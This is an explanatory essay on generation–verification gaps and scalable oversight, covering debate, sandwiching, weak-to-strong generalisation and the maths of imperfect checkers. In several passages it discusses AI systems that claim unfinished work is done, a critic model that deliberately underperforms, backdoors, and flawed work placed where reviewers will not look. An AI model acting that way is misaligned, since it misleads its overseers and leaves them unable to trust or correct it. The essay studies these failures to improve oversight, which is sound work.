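# Generation–verification gaps: do easily checked test tasks mislead about fuzzy ones?

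## Why is AI oversight tested on tasks with known answers, and what is the worry?

A generation–verification gap is the amount by which checking an answer is easier or more accurate than producing it. Many plans for supervising very capable AI systems depend on this gap, because people who could not do a system's work themselves might still be able to tell good work from bad. Researchers have mostly tested these plans on mathematics, code, puzzles and reading comprehension, where someone already knows the right answer. Critics suspect that the plans do well there largely because such answers are easy to check, and that they would do much worse on ethics, strategy or the question of whether an AI system is safe.

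Developers now steer language models largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's outputs and training makes the highly rated kinds of behaviour more common. This works as long as the overseer, the person or weaker model judging a stronger system's output, can tell good from bad. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes how this becomes harder as tasks do. A person can show a robot how to pick up a block. They may be unable to steer it through a backflip but can still see whether it succeeded. On harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice without help. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives the hypothetical example of a system that writes a million lines of very complicated code, which no human reviewer could reliably judge for safety or for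 whether it follows the user's intentions. A milder form of the problem may already exist. *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, an April 2026 essay from Redwood Research, describes AI systems that oversell their work or claim to have finished when they have not, mostly on larger tasks that a program cannot easily check. However, the essay draws on its writer's own experience and offers no systematic count.

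Scalable oversight usually refers to methods that aim to let an overseer judge work beyond their unaided ability. For instance, an overseer might have one AI system criticise another's work, or split a hard question into easier ones. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, want such methods to stay reliable after models reach and pass roughly human-level performance. Leike (2024), in *Scaling Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a talk about experiments he worked on at OpenAI, says these methods all rest on the assumption that evaluation is easier than generation. On this assumption, judging work is easier than doing it, an AI assistant makes judging easier still, and the assistant's help is itself easier to judge than to produce. CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, goes further in its textbook chapter *Oversight*,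 stating that scalable oversight is viable only if verification is easier than generation.

To test an oversight method, an experimenter must compare the overseer's verdicts with the right answers, so someone must know those answers. Nobody reliably knows them for the tasks on which people want scalable oversight. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) treats this as true by definition, since a task that humans could evaluate well would not need the method. In the words of the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, "humans can't evaluate, so how are we going to evaluate?" Researchers therefore use a proxy task, which is easy to score and stands in for the target task, the one they care about. In an example from *GENIES* (2023), developers can check a model's answer to a request for a healthy grocery list, but they want to know how the same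 model will handle the instruction to "make sweeping advances in AI safety research", where they cannot check its answer.

The need for a score also limits which tasks researchers study. *Benchmarking Real Work* points out that tests of AI capability tend to leave out tasks that are hard to grade, and there is no obvious reason why oversight experiments would be different.

### Crisp tasks and fuzzy ones

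Generation means producing an answer, proof, program, plan or argument. Verification, or checking, means deciding whether a given answer is correct or good enough. Generating a Sudoku solution means filling in the blank grid by trial and error, while verifying one takes only a quick look along the rows, columns and boxes for repeated digits. The gap in difficulty is wide for Sudoku, but it can be narrow, or even negative when checking is harder than generating. CeSIA gives the example of software security, where making sure that a program withstands every attack can be harder than writing the program, because the checker has to rule out every hole that an attacker could use.

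A Sudoku is also a crisp task, meaning that the criteria for success are clear and experts reliably agree on whether a solution meets them. A fuzzy task has no clear criteria, and reasonable experts may disagree about it. A fuzzy task can still be easy. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, gives the example of deciding whether an image contains a bus. People judge this easily, even though it is hard to specify exactly what makes the answer right.

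They contrast this with hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, on which human judgement is also systematically wrong. One of their main examples is judging what an experiment implies about a future model. Suppose a team builds a small model with a hidden goal and shows that some test detects it. There is no agreed criterion for deciding whether the test would also detect a hidden goal in a far more capable successor, and the team cannot safely find out by releasing the successor and watching. If reviewers tend to be too generous towards such tests, ordinary research may not reveal their error.

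Writers have not always used "fuzzy" in this sense. Cotra (2021), in *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, applied the word to tasks for which no simple algorithm supplies an adequate training signal, and *Benchmarking Real Work* calls a task fuzzy to the degree that it is hard to evaluate. But a task can have unclear criteria without being hard to evaluate, and the reverse. In the bus example, the criteria are unclear but judging is easy. In the board game Go, the criterion is clear, since the aim is to win, but Cotra notes that even top players probably could not reliably recognise some of the best program's moves as good.

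### Sandwiching, debate and the performance gap recovered

Cotra proposed an experimental design called sandwiching, in which non-experts supervise a model that is more capable than they are at some task but less capable than experts. The experts take part only at the end, when they score how well the non-experts did.

In debate, two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question, and a less informed judge picks the winner. The design relies on Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

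Another line of work asks how far a strong model can rise above the mistakes of a weak supervisor. Burns and colleagues had a small model label a set of examples, trained a larger model on those labels, and compared the result with what the larger model achieves when it learns from correct labels instead. Their measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (achieved − weak) / (ceiling − weak)

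If the weak supervisor scores 60%, the ceiling is 90% and the achieved score is 75%, then PGR = (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5.

A PGR of 0 means that the strong model did no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means that it lost nothing by learning from bad labels. Anthropic's *Automated alignment researchers* reports a PGR of 0.23 for methods that two human researchers tuned for a week, and 0.97 for methods that AI agents then found on the same small models. The headline of The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* says that this gain vanished in production. Each of the three terms in the PGR formula is a score against correct labels, so nobody can compute a PGR for a task that has no answer key.

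### The argument against trusting the results

The worry about all this evidence can take the form of a short argument.

1. Oversight methods have succeeded on proxy tasks.
2. On those proxy tasks, checking an answer is cheap.
3. Cheap checking causes much of the success.
4. On the target tasks, checking is not cheap.
5. So success on the proxy tasks is weak evidence about the target tasks.

The first premise is roughly right, with exceptions. Bowman and colleagues found that people who could consult an unreliable chatbot scored higher than the chatbot alone and higher than they did unaided. In the most recent debate experiment, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), debate raised the accuracy of human judges from 41.3% to 57.6%, but the study casts doubt on whether it helps weaker AI judges. The successes may also be limited even among proxy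 tasks. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (2025) argues that the existing experiments, most of them on debate, do not generalise to other oversight methods.

Premises 2 to 4 are empirical, and researchers can test them separately. They can test whether answers to a given proxy task are easy to check by measuring how quickly and accurately overseers judge them. Testing the causal premise (3) requires varying the ease of checking while holding the rest fixed, because an oversight method could succeed for other reasons. For example, Bowman and colleagues expected their chatbot to contribute specialist knowledge that the participants lacked, and a person can benefit from being told a fact without having an easy way to check it. If such benefits explain most of the success, the conclusion would not follow even if checking were easy on every proxy task and hard on every target task.

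People who work on oversight disagree most openly about premise 4. Leike claims that evaluation is easier than generation "in particular for alignment research", the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Bowkis and colleagues hold that human judgement of such research is systematically flawed. Both claims could be true, because a reviewer might find it much easier to assess a safety argument than to write one and still approve too many bad ones. The gap measures how much easier checking is than generating, but an overseer deciding whether to deploy a system needs checking to be reliable in absolute terms.

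Some developers draw the same line between kinds of task. *Automated alignment researchers* (2026), a second Anthropic study from that August, calls its own setting comparatively safe to automate because "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human, decides" whether a fix works. In its technical post on the earlier experiment, Anthropic calls such problems "outcome-gradable" and suggests that a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would make it possible to work on problems that are not. The argument casts doubt on this step from proxy to target, but its conclusion is only that success on gradable tasks is weak evidence that a method will work on fuzzy ones, not that the method will fail on them.

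### Having the answer key and being able to check

Every scored experiment uses a task with known answers, because the experimenter needs the right answer (the ground truth) to score the results. The overseer doesn't need to see that answer or have an easy way to work it out. Known answers are therefore a bad reason to accept premise 2, that checking is easy on these tasks.

Leike describes an experiment in which his team could easily check the answers but the human judges could not. The team had a set of programs written by a model, together with test cases that showed which programs worked. The judges had to say whether a program was flawed, with or without an AI critic pointing out possible bugs, and they were not allowed to write tests or run the code. Reading-comprehension experiments similarly restrict access to the text. Bowman and colleagues gave people five minutes to answer questions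 about a story of some 5,000 words, which would ordinarily take 15 to 30 minutes to read. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), the judge cannot see the story at all.

Such restrictions can fail. In each of Bowman and colleagues' two tasks, one of the five participants did far better than the rest without any assistance (89% against 49% on the timed stories) and beat the model. The team excluded both participants from the results because they could answer the questions alone, so they could not stand in for overseers who need help.

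A restriction on the judge may also leave it some ability to check. Irving and colleagues ran an early debate experiment on images of handwritten digits, in which the judge was a program that saw only a handful of pixels, chosen by the debaters. The experimenters knew every digit. The judge could rely on each pixel being genuine, and Irving and colleagues state that debate works only if the revealed material "cannot be a lie". This check is small but completely reliable, and a judge of research strategy would often have nothing like it. Researchers have to work out for each experiment how much the result depends on such checks.

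If an overseer can easily check an answer, an experimenter can easily score it, which is probably why easy checking and easy scoring so often go together. But an experimenter with an answer key can sometimes score answers that an overseer can't easily check, so having a key doesn't settle whether premise 2 is true.

Hiding the answer key from the judge does not make a task fuzzy. A question about a story that the judge cannot read still has an answer on which every careful reader agrees, and the experiment depends on that agreement. There may be no group of experts whose agreement deserves the same trust when the question is what an experiment implies about a future model. Bowkis and colleagues suggest two substitutes for such questions: tasks that specialists judge well and outsiders judge badly, and research problems that were settled only after a model's training data ends. In both cases,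 somebody has still found the answer by other means.

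## What is a generation–verification gap, and how is it measured?

We need a measure of how easy checking is to judge how far it explains a result. At least three are in use, and they can give different results for the same task. The computational measure compares how quickly the work of finding an answer and the work of checking one grow as problems get bigger. The economic measure compares the hours or money each takes. The statistical measure compares the accuracy of a model's answers before and after the model filters them using its own judgments of which are correct.

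### Problem size

Computer scientists call a procedure fast if its running time grows no quicker than some fixed power of the problem's size, such as the square or the cube. P is the class of yes/no problems that a fast procedure can solve. NP is the class of yes/no problems where every "yes" has evidence that a fast procedure can check. One problem in NP is whether a partly filled Sudoku grid of any size has a valid completion, and the evidence is the completed grid. Every problem in P is also in NP, because a fast procedure can check an answer by solving the problem again. P ≠ NP is the conjecture that some problems in NP are not in P, which would mean that no fast procedure can find their solutions even though a fast procedure can check them.

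Nobody has proved this about NP, although Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) write in *The Future of Facts* that generating a solution is "provably harder" than checking one for many problems. The practical evidence for an asymmetry is still strong. John D. Cook's blog post *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) gives the example of multiplying two 1,000-digit prime numbers and asking someone to recover them from the product. Checking a proposed pair takes a split second, but finding it is practically impossible.

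The gap between generating and verifying tends to be larger for claims that something exists. One example proves that a solution exists, but as John D. Cook points out, it is harder to certify that there is none, since the searcher may not have looked hard enough. Some problems have a short certificate that no solution exists, but many don't. Software security has this difficulty because verifying that software is secure means showing that no exploitable flaw exists.

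P and NP concern the hardest cases of a problem as its size grows without limit. They don't directly apply to a puzzle of one particular size, or to how well a given person or model can check it.

### Hours and money

Dividing the effort of producing an answer by the effort of checking one to a stated accuracy gives a measure closer to what an overseer cares about. In an invented example, a program takes ten hours to write, a one-hour review catches 70% of faulty programs, and an eight-hour review catches 95%. The ratio is 10 at the lower standard and 1.25 at the higher one. Without the stated accuracy, the ratio means very little, because anyone can glance at a long report and approve it in a minute.

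The ratio also depends on whose time and money it counts. A language model may write a program in a minute for a few cents, while a human review takes far more of both. The overseer may still save time compared with writing the program alone. For oversight, a more useful ratio therefore compares what the overseer would spend doing the work with what the overseer spends checking it. This ratio has no finite value for work the overseer could not do with any amount of time or money.

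### Accuracy before and after filtering

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, give the statistical measure a formal definition. Let f be the model that produces answers, g the model that checks them, and J the average score against the right answers. Then:

gap(f, g) = J(f reweighted by g) − J(f)

Reweighting means multiplying the probability of each answer by a weight that depends on g's verdict, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Filtering is the simplest case, with a weight of 1 for answers that pass and 0 for the rest. Song and colleagues sampled 128 answers to each question, had a model judge each answer once, and kept those that scored above a threshold. For example, if 30% of the samples are right and 45% of the kept ones are, the gap is 15 percentage points. In most of their experiments f and g are the same model, so the gap measures how much a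 model can gain from checking its own answers.

This number depends on the producer as well as the checker. If a model gives the same answer every time, filtering can't change its score, so its gap is zero even with a perfect checker. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one percentage point. Song and colleagues therefore define a second version, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. A rise from 30% to 45% on one question counts as 15/70, or about 0.21.

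Sudoku shows how the measures can differ. Solving Sudoku grids of arbitrary size is NP-hard (at least as hard as any problem in NP), while checking a finished grid is fast, so the computational gap is large if P ≠ NP. Song and colleagues tested language models on 288 four-by-four puzzles. For three Qwen-2 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the statistical gap was within 0.1 points of zero. The 72-billion-parameter model gained 17 points. The smaller models could not benefit from the easy check because they could not do it reliably.

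Song and colleagues suggest that most models' training data includes people checking mathematics but not Sudoku, though they acknowledge that this explanation came after the results. The conflict is also smaller than it seems, because the theory of NP-hardness implies nothing about a grid as small as four by four.

### Why yes/no scores are hard to compare with answers

Subtracting a model's accuracy in producing answers from its accuracy in checking them can overstate the gap, because guessing may succeed more often at checking. Many tests of checking present right and wrong answers in equal numbers and count the correct verdicts, so someone who flips a coin gets 50% right. If the same person had to name a country's capital by picking at random from a list of 200 capitals, they would be right 0.5% of the time. The subtraction gives them a verification advantage of almost 50 points, although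 they cannot check anything.

The problem gets worse when right and wrong answers are not equally common. If 90% of the candidate answers are right, a checker that labels every answer correct scores 90%. Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the best score a checker could get by giving every answer the same verdict, so a checker gets credit only for improving on that baseline.

The scale used to score checking can change both the size and the direction of the gap. GPT 5.4, an OpenAI model, was tested on the final scores of basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right final score half the time, accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. Its average checking accuracy was therefore 84%, 34 points above its accuracy at production. Subtracting the 0.5 expected from guessing lowers the checking result to 0.34, 16 points below production.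 But these two numbers aren't comparable, because a perfect checker would get only 0.5 on the corrected scale. Rescaling so that guessing gets 0 and perfect checking gets 1 gives 0.68, 18 points above production.

The statistical gap avoids this difficulty because both of its terms measure the accuracy of answers. But its value depends on how the experimenter uses verdicts to filter those answers.

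### Banana or London

The choice of wrong candidates can matter as much as the scale. Davidson and colleagues point out that "Banana" is much easier to reject as the capital of France than "London" is. A checker that knows only that capitals are cities would accept Paris and London but reject Banana. On a balanced test, it would score 100% if every wrong candidate were Banana, but only 50%, the same as random guessing, if every wrong candidate were London.

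Davidson and colleagues also measured this effect by asking GPT 5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models whether a given song held a given place in the American singles chart in a given week. The models were worse at rejecting a song that had held that place in a nearby week than at rejecting another random song from the top ten. The difference was largest for songs one week away and faded at around five weeks.

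In an oversight experiment, the wrong answers usually come from another model, and some models make more convincing mistakes than others. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models answer questions in mathematics, general knowledge and logical reasoning, then had each model judge answers from all 15. Checkers caught weak models' errors more often than strong models' errors. They also accepted right answers more often on easy problems than on hard ones. Song and colleagues found that, with the same checker, the gap shrank as the model producing the answers became more capable.

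A checker's error rate therefore depends on the problems and on the source of the answers. Tests on a weak model's mistakes are likely to overestimate how well an overseer would catch a stronger model's mistakes.

### What a checker's errors do to the accepted answers

Three numbers determine the accuracy of the answers a checker accepts. The base accuracy, p, is the share of all answers that are right. The true acceptance rate, t, is the share of right answers that the checker accepts, and the false acceptance rate, β, is the share of wrong answers that it accepts.

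Out of N answers, pN are right and the checker accepts ptN of them. The other (1 − p)N are wrong and it accepts (1 − p)βN of those. Dividing the right accepted answers by all accepted answers, N cancels:

accuracy of accepted answers = pt / (pt + (1 − p)β)

Of 1,000 answers with p = 0.2 and t = 0.9, 200 are right and 800 are wrong, and the checker passes 180 of the right ones. The table shows how much the outcome depends on β, and includes a case in which right answers are a tenth as common.

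| Base accuracy p | False acceptance rate β | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Accuracy of accepted answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 180 | 40 | 82% |
| 0.2 | 0.4 | 180 | 320 | 36% |
| 0.02 | 0.05 | 18 | 49 | 27% |

The checker in the second row would score 75% on a balanced test, but most of what it accepts is wrong. The third row uses the same checker as the first, but the results are much worse because there are many more wrong answers for it to let through. An overseer faces the same situation when a task is so hard that good answers are rare.

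The formula is easier to understand in terms of odds, the number of right answers per wrong one. Checking multiplies these odds by t/β. In the first row, it multiplies them by 18, from 0.25 to 4.5. Raising t from 0.9 to 1 would lift the accuracy of the accepted answers only from 82% to 83%, while halving β to 0.025 would lift it to 90%. If t equals β, the verdicts carry no information and the accuracy stays at p. If t is lower than β, filtering lowers the accuracy.

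The formula describes a pool of answers that may come from many questions, so some of the improvement can come from leaving questions unanswered. The statistical gap, by contrast, reweights the answers to each question separately. Zhou and colleagues, who compute a similar quantity, return to the unfiltered answers whenever a checker rejects every answer to a question. The appropriate calculation depends on whether the overseer is allowed to leave a question unanswered.

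### Why more samples do not lift the ceiling

If a checker takes little compute to run, an overseer can keep sampling answers until one passes. With the numbers in the first row of the table, a single sample has a 22% chance of passing, and ten samples give a 92% chance that at least one does. But an answer that passes is right only 82% of the time, whether it was the first sample or the tenth. More sampling makes the overseer more likely to get an accepted answer, but it doesn't make the checker any better at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones.

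*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) demonstrated this ceiling on short programming exercises. The checker was the set of tests that came with each exercise, and a much larger hidden set served as a proxy for correctness. Programs that passed the original tests were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For several of these models, a passing program was less likely to be right than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, a stronger model, so no amount of sampling could bring them up to GPT-4o's accuracy. The formula predicts part of this pattern, since a lower p means lower accuracy among accepted answers even when β stays the same.

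When tasks vary in difficulty, extra sampling can even lower the accuracy of the accepted answers. For the small model Llama 3.1 8B, Stroebl and colleagues estimate that 58% of the exercises are easy, where an attempt has an 87% chance of being right, and 42% are hard, where the chance is 13%. In their model, the tests pass every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. With these values, the formula gives an accuracy of 96% for accepted programs on easy exercises and 37% on hard ones.

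After one attempt, 67% of the exercises have a passing program, and 84% of those programs are correct. If sampling continues until every exercise has a passing program, only 72% of the programs are correct, because the exercises left for later attempts are mostly hard. Per 100 exercises, the number of correct programs rises from about 56 to 72, but the number of wrong ones rises from 11 to 28. If a wrong program does as much harm as a correct one does good, it is best to stop after two attempts. In their own experiments, Stroebl and colleagues treated a wrong program as doing four times as much harm as a correct one did good, and the best number of attempts was five or fewer for each of the four models they plotted.

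The ceiling disappears if β is zero. A proof checker, which verifies each step of a formal proof, comes close to this, and then even a low t only means a longer wait for an accepted answer. When β is higher, an overseer can lower it by adding a different check. Suppose two checks each have t = 0.9 and β = 0.4, their errors are independent, and an answer must pass both. Then t falls to 0.81 and β to 0.16, which raises the accuracy of accepted answers from 36% to 56% when p = 0.2. Song and colleagues found a similar gain for the largest Qwen-2 model, whose gap was 3.65 points when an answer had to pass three different kinds of check and 2.51 points with the best single one. Repeating a check that makes the same mistakes each time would not produce this gain.

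### Easier to check, but reliable enough?

A positive gap means that checking improves on producing, but the checking may still be too unreliable to trust. The checker with β = 0.4 raises accuracy from 20% to 36%, a gap of 16 points, yet almost two in three of the answers it accepts are wrong. In a real case, the large Qwen-2 model's filtering nearly tripled its accuracy on Sudoku, from about 9% to 26%, but roughly three quarters of the answers it kept were wrong. Conversely, a model that is right 99% of the time has almost no room for a gap, and an overseer might reasonably accept its answers without one.

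How reliable a checker must be depends on the stakes. If accepting a right answer brings benefit B and accepting a wrong one does harm C, accepting answers is worthwhile on average only when the accuracy of accepted answers is above C / (B + C). When the harm is four times the benefit, the threshold is 80%, and the checker with β = 0.05 just exceeds it. When the harm is 99 times the benefit, the threshold is 99%. With p = 0.2 and t = 0.9, the checker could then pass at most about one in 440 wrong answers.

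To be 95% confident that β was below one in 440, an experimenter would need to test the checker on about 1,300 wrong answers, even if it passed none of them. The experimenter would also have to know that all 1,300 were wrong, and the answers would have to be as convincing as the mistakes of the system that the overseer will eventually face. Collecting such a set is feasible for short programs with good tests. Nobody has one for arguments about the safety of a future model, where experts may disagree about which arguments are unsound.

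## Is checking easier than producing in general?

Leike (2022), in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*, argues that checking is generally easier than producing, not just on puzzles. He wants AI systems to do most alignment research while people focus on judging it.

Besides NP problems, Leike gives examples from ordinary life. Spectators can tell who is winning a football match or a game of StarCraft, although few could play at that level. Shoppers can compare smartphones they could never build. Companies spend far less time assessing employees than the employees spend working, and he argues that promotions and firings would be essentially random if the assessments carried no information. Reviewers spend about 12 hours in total on a conference paper that took over 1,000 hours to write, yet they agree more often than they would by chance.

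These examples are not a random sample of human work. Leike notes that a sport is only worth watching if the audience can judge the play, so the sports people watch will tend to support his principle. He also mentions that it fails in the market for nutritional supplements, where buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to check what they are taking, and low-quality products are widespread.

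Paul Christiano, a co-author of the original debate paper, relies on the same principle in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). Eliezer Yudkowsky doubts that people could verify an AI system's most consequential proposals, such as contributions to alignment research. Christiano considers this overconfident and writes that in research and development, verification is "much, much easier than generation in virtually every domain". He has since given examples such as recognising a good computer science paper, confirming a theory in physics and testing whether a computer chip works. He believes the same holds for philosophy and alignment ideas, particularly if whoever proposes an idea must also justify it convincingly.

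Leike acknowledges that examples from other fields do not prove the principle for alignment research. He adds that if it failed there, human researchers would be in trouble too, because someone who solved the problem could not convince anyone else. But this only shows that it would be bad if the principle were false. Reviewers might also accept arguments whose flaws they do not see.

### A program that halts

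John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks the intuition that checking is easier than producing comes from looking at the wrong problems. NP contains only problems whose "yes" answers are easy to check given the right evidence, so P ≠ NP would show only that checking can be much easier than producing for problems of that kind.

His counterexample concerns computer programs, some of which eventually stop, or halt, while others run for ever.

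1. The property we want is that a program halts.
2. The production task is to write one program with this property. A program that prints a single word and stops is enough.
3. The checking task is to take a given program and decide whether it halts.
4. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no single procedure can do this correctly for every program.

Producing is therefore trivial, and checking is impossible in general. The argument is valid, but it gives the checker a harder task, because the producer can choose the simplest program that works and the checker has to handle any program. An overseer only needs to check the output they are given, and a program that prints one word is about as easy to check as it is to write.

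Christiano illustrates this reply with a pile of sand. Someone who has to make a pile more than six inches tall can avoid any doubt by making it twelve inches. A customer who receives a pile of 6.0000001 inches would need very precise instruments to check it, but could instead ask for a taller one. Similarly, an overseer who receives a program that halts only if ordinary arithmetic contains a contradiction can ask for one that more obviously halts.

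The overseer can also ask for evidence. The newsletter Computer Things points out that a claim that a program halts can come with the number of steps it takes. The checker runs the program for that many steps and sees whether it has stopped. This always works in principle, though it could take far too long if the number is enormous. No comparable kind of evidence covers every program that runs for ever, because watching a program for a million steps doesn't show whether it will stop later.

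Cases where a particular output is difficult to check are harder to dismiss. Anyone with a computer can multiply two large secret primes, but nobody knows a fast way to confirm that the product has exactly two prime factors without finding them. Leike's own exceptions have the same structure. It is easy to encrypt a picture of a dog, but very hard for someone else to tell that the resulting data contains one. In these cases the producer knows something the checker does not, and checking becomes easy once the producer reveals the primes or the key.

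Checking can also be easier than producing when producing requires a secret. During the talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, an audience member observed that digital signatures are very hard to produce without the secret key, but anyone can verify them.

The halting example is also about what a computer could do with unlimited time, which is a poor guide to how much time a task takes. Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato prove that finding true statements about a program and checking them are equivalent problems when there are only finitely many possible statements, because someone who can check any one statement can try them all in turn. Trying them all might take longer than the age of the universe, so checking can still be far easier in practice.

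### What buyers do not notice

Wentworth's other argument, in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), does not depend on computability. He expects that research into any one of the things in his house, such as his monitor, refrigerator or flip-flops, would usually reveal flaws that he would gladly have paid to avoid. Buyers who do not notice a flaw will not choose a different product because of it, so manufacturers have an incentive to fix only the flaws that buyers notice.

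Wentworth illustrates this in *Everything I Need To Know About Takeoff Speeds* with a portable air conditioner that was rated 4.7 on average on Amazon, with only four one-star reviews out of 104. Its single hose blows air out of the room, which draws warm air in from outside. Customers feel the cold air from the machine and do not notice the warm air coming in. In the debate that followed, one estimate put the loss of efficiency at 20 to 30%, less than Wentworth seemed to imply but still substantial.

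He expects the same to happen when people delegate alignment research to AI. The work would look good on everything reviewers knew to examine but have flaws they did not think to look for. He thinks much of an expert's skill is knowing which questions to ask, so a non-expert can't easily gain that skill by hiring someone.

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, replied that Wentworth's argument confuses "checking is easier than producing" with "checking is easy". A refrigerator with a hidden flaw is a counterexample to the first claim only if the buyer would have found it easier to make a better refrigerator than to notice the flaw, which seems unlikely. Someone who has never thought about air leaking into a room would probably not design an air conditioner that prevents it. Other participants denied that Christiano believes checking is generally easy, and one mentioned that he thinks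 it is hard to judge whether a job candidate is good.

Shah is right about the comparative claim, but it matters most when the alternative to delegating is doing the work oneself. If people could instead choose not to build a powerful AI system, they would need checks that are reliable in absolute terms.

Wentworth therefore argues that a single property can be enough to block delegation if people can't survive a system that lacks it and can't check whether a system has it. One of his candidates is the absence of strategic deception. A critic replied that developers don't have to detect every form of deception, because they can look for the simpler forms, treat them as evidence that their training tends to produce deceptive systems, and then stop or change the training. This would help if the simple and subtle forms tend to occur together, but it would fail if training removed only the forms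 that developers can detect.

### Problems that nobody has written down

Wentworth also claims that most real problems are "outside of NP". For example, he can't write a test that only the best refrigerator for him, judged by his own long-term values, would pass. Even a mathematical proof that a refrigerator was the best would not help, because he could not tell whether the proof's assumptions about his values were right.

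But complexity classes only contain precisely stated problems. Counting the solutions of a large logical formula is probably outside NP, but a simple, very slow method is to try every possible combination. Choosing the best refrigerator has no such method, because nobody has said exactly what "best" means. Its difficulty is therefore no evidence about NP, and P ≠ NP gives no reason to think the choice is easy to check.

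Specifying a problem can take as much effort as checking a solution would save. Suppose a client hires a contractor to write part of an app. Software tools can prove that a program meets a formal specification, but someone has to write the specification, and Wentworth thinks this takes at least as much work as writing the program. A client without a specification can still try the app and see whether they like it, but this does little to reveal security holes.

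Sometimes checking is hard because information is missing, even though the criterion is clear. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if each of 100 workers does their part correctly. If it fails, a worker may have no idea whether their own part caused the failure, and finding out would be a large and expensive project. Thinking longer would not help much without a way to test the parts separately.

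### When someone chooses where the flaw is

In response to the pile of sand, Wentworth argues that borderline cases are not the only danger. Checking is hard when a property has to hold for all inputs, as with software security, and harder still when someone is looking for an input that the checker will miss. A programmer may know exactly which attacks a reviewer will try.

In a hypothetical example, a program has 1,000 functions and a reviewer has time to inspect 50 of them, chosen at random. If a careless author has left flaws in 20 functions, the reviewer has about a 64% chance of finding at least one and learning that the work is poor. A malicious author needs only one flaw, which the reviewer has a 5% chance of finding. If the author can predict which functions the reviewer will choose, that chance falls to zero.

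Leike accepts much of this. He notes that someone can plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the randomness used in training, and a reviewer who doesn't know this trick would approve the code. He also worries about code that is too dangerous to run before it is reviewed. Rewriting such code from scratch might be easier than finding a hidden flaw in it.

Work can mislead reviewers even when its author is not malicious. A comment on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, a forum discussion of an earlier proposal by Leike, points out that selecting the research strategies that look most promising to reviewers also favours strategies that fool them.

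Christiano replies that a security hole is very hard to find but usually easy to confirm after somebody has pointed it out. An overseer can therefore ask other AI systems to look for holes and check only what they report. Mathematics has a similar case. Alfred Kempe's proof that four colours are enough for any map stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found the error, but Heawood's counterexample was much easier to check than to find.

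To test his claim, Christiano looked at entries to the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write code that looks innocent but misbehaves. He found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly with an explanation. Wentworth objected that people tend not to notice the cases where this fails, so not having seen any is weak evidence. Christiano answered that software allows an independent test, since someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking into the system. Researchers could use this test to look for holes that take a reviewer ten or a hundred hours to understand even with an explanation. There is no equivalent test for arguments about ethics or long-term strategy.

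Even if every reported hole is easy to confirm, the overseer still has to judge how likely a hole is when nobody reports one. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a program has a hole, and an AI critic would report an existing hole 80% of the time and never raise a false alarm. If the critic reports nothing, the chance of a hole falls to 0.06/0.76, or about 8%. If the critic would report only 10% of holes, because it lacks the skill or deliberately underperforms, the chance falls only to about 28%. The overseer would therefore need to know how often the critic reports existing holes, which may be hard to learn without a set of programs with known holes.

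### Questioning a more powerful prover

Complexity theorists have studied how much a judge with limited computing power can learn from a more powerful party it does not trust. In an interactive proof, the judge asks this party, called the prover, a series of questions, some chosen at random. The prover's computing power can be unlimited. An honest prover should be able to convince the judge of any true claim, but no prover should have more than a small chance of convincing it of a false one.

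IP is the class of problems a fast judge can settle in this way. PSPACE is the class of problems a computer can solve using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size, however long it takes. Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that IP = PSPACE. PSPACE includes all of NP and probably much more, although nobody has proved that it is larger. A judge who can ask questions can therefore probably check claims that have no short written evidence.

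A small example shows how this is possible for counting solutions. Let x and y each be 0 or 1, and let

f(x, y) = x + y − xy

This equals 1 if at least one of the variables is 1, and 0 otherwise. The prover claims that three of the four combinations give 1, so that the four values of f add up to 3.

1. The prover adds up f over both values of y and sends the result, g(x) = x + 1. The judge checks that g(0) + g(1) = 1 + 2 = 3.
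2. The judge picks a random number, say 5, and asks the prover to justify g(5) = 6. The prover sends h(y) = f(5, y) = 5 − 4y, and the judge checks that h(0) + h(1) = 5 + 1 = 6.
3. The judge picks another random number, say 2, calculates f(5, 2) = −3 without help, and sees that this matches h(2) = −3.

Suppose the prover had falsely claimed that the total was 4. To pass the first check, it would have to send a false line such as g(x) = 2x + 1. Two different lines cross at most once, so the false line almost certainly gives the wrong value at the judge's random number. At 5, it gives 11 instead of 6. The prover must then support this wrong value with another false line, which the judge will almost certainly detect in the final calculation. If the judge picks each number from a million possibilities, the false claim passes with a probability of at most two in a million.

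With two variables, the judge could simply have tried all four combinations. With 100 variables there are about 10³⁰ combinations, but the judge needs only 100 rounds. (Larger formulas generally produce curves that can cross several times, so the judge has to pick from a wider range of numbers.)

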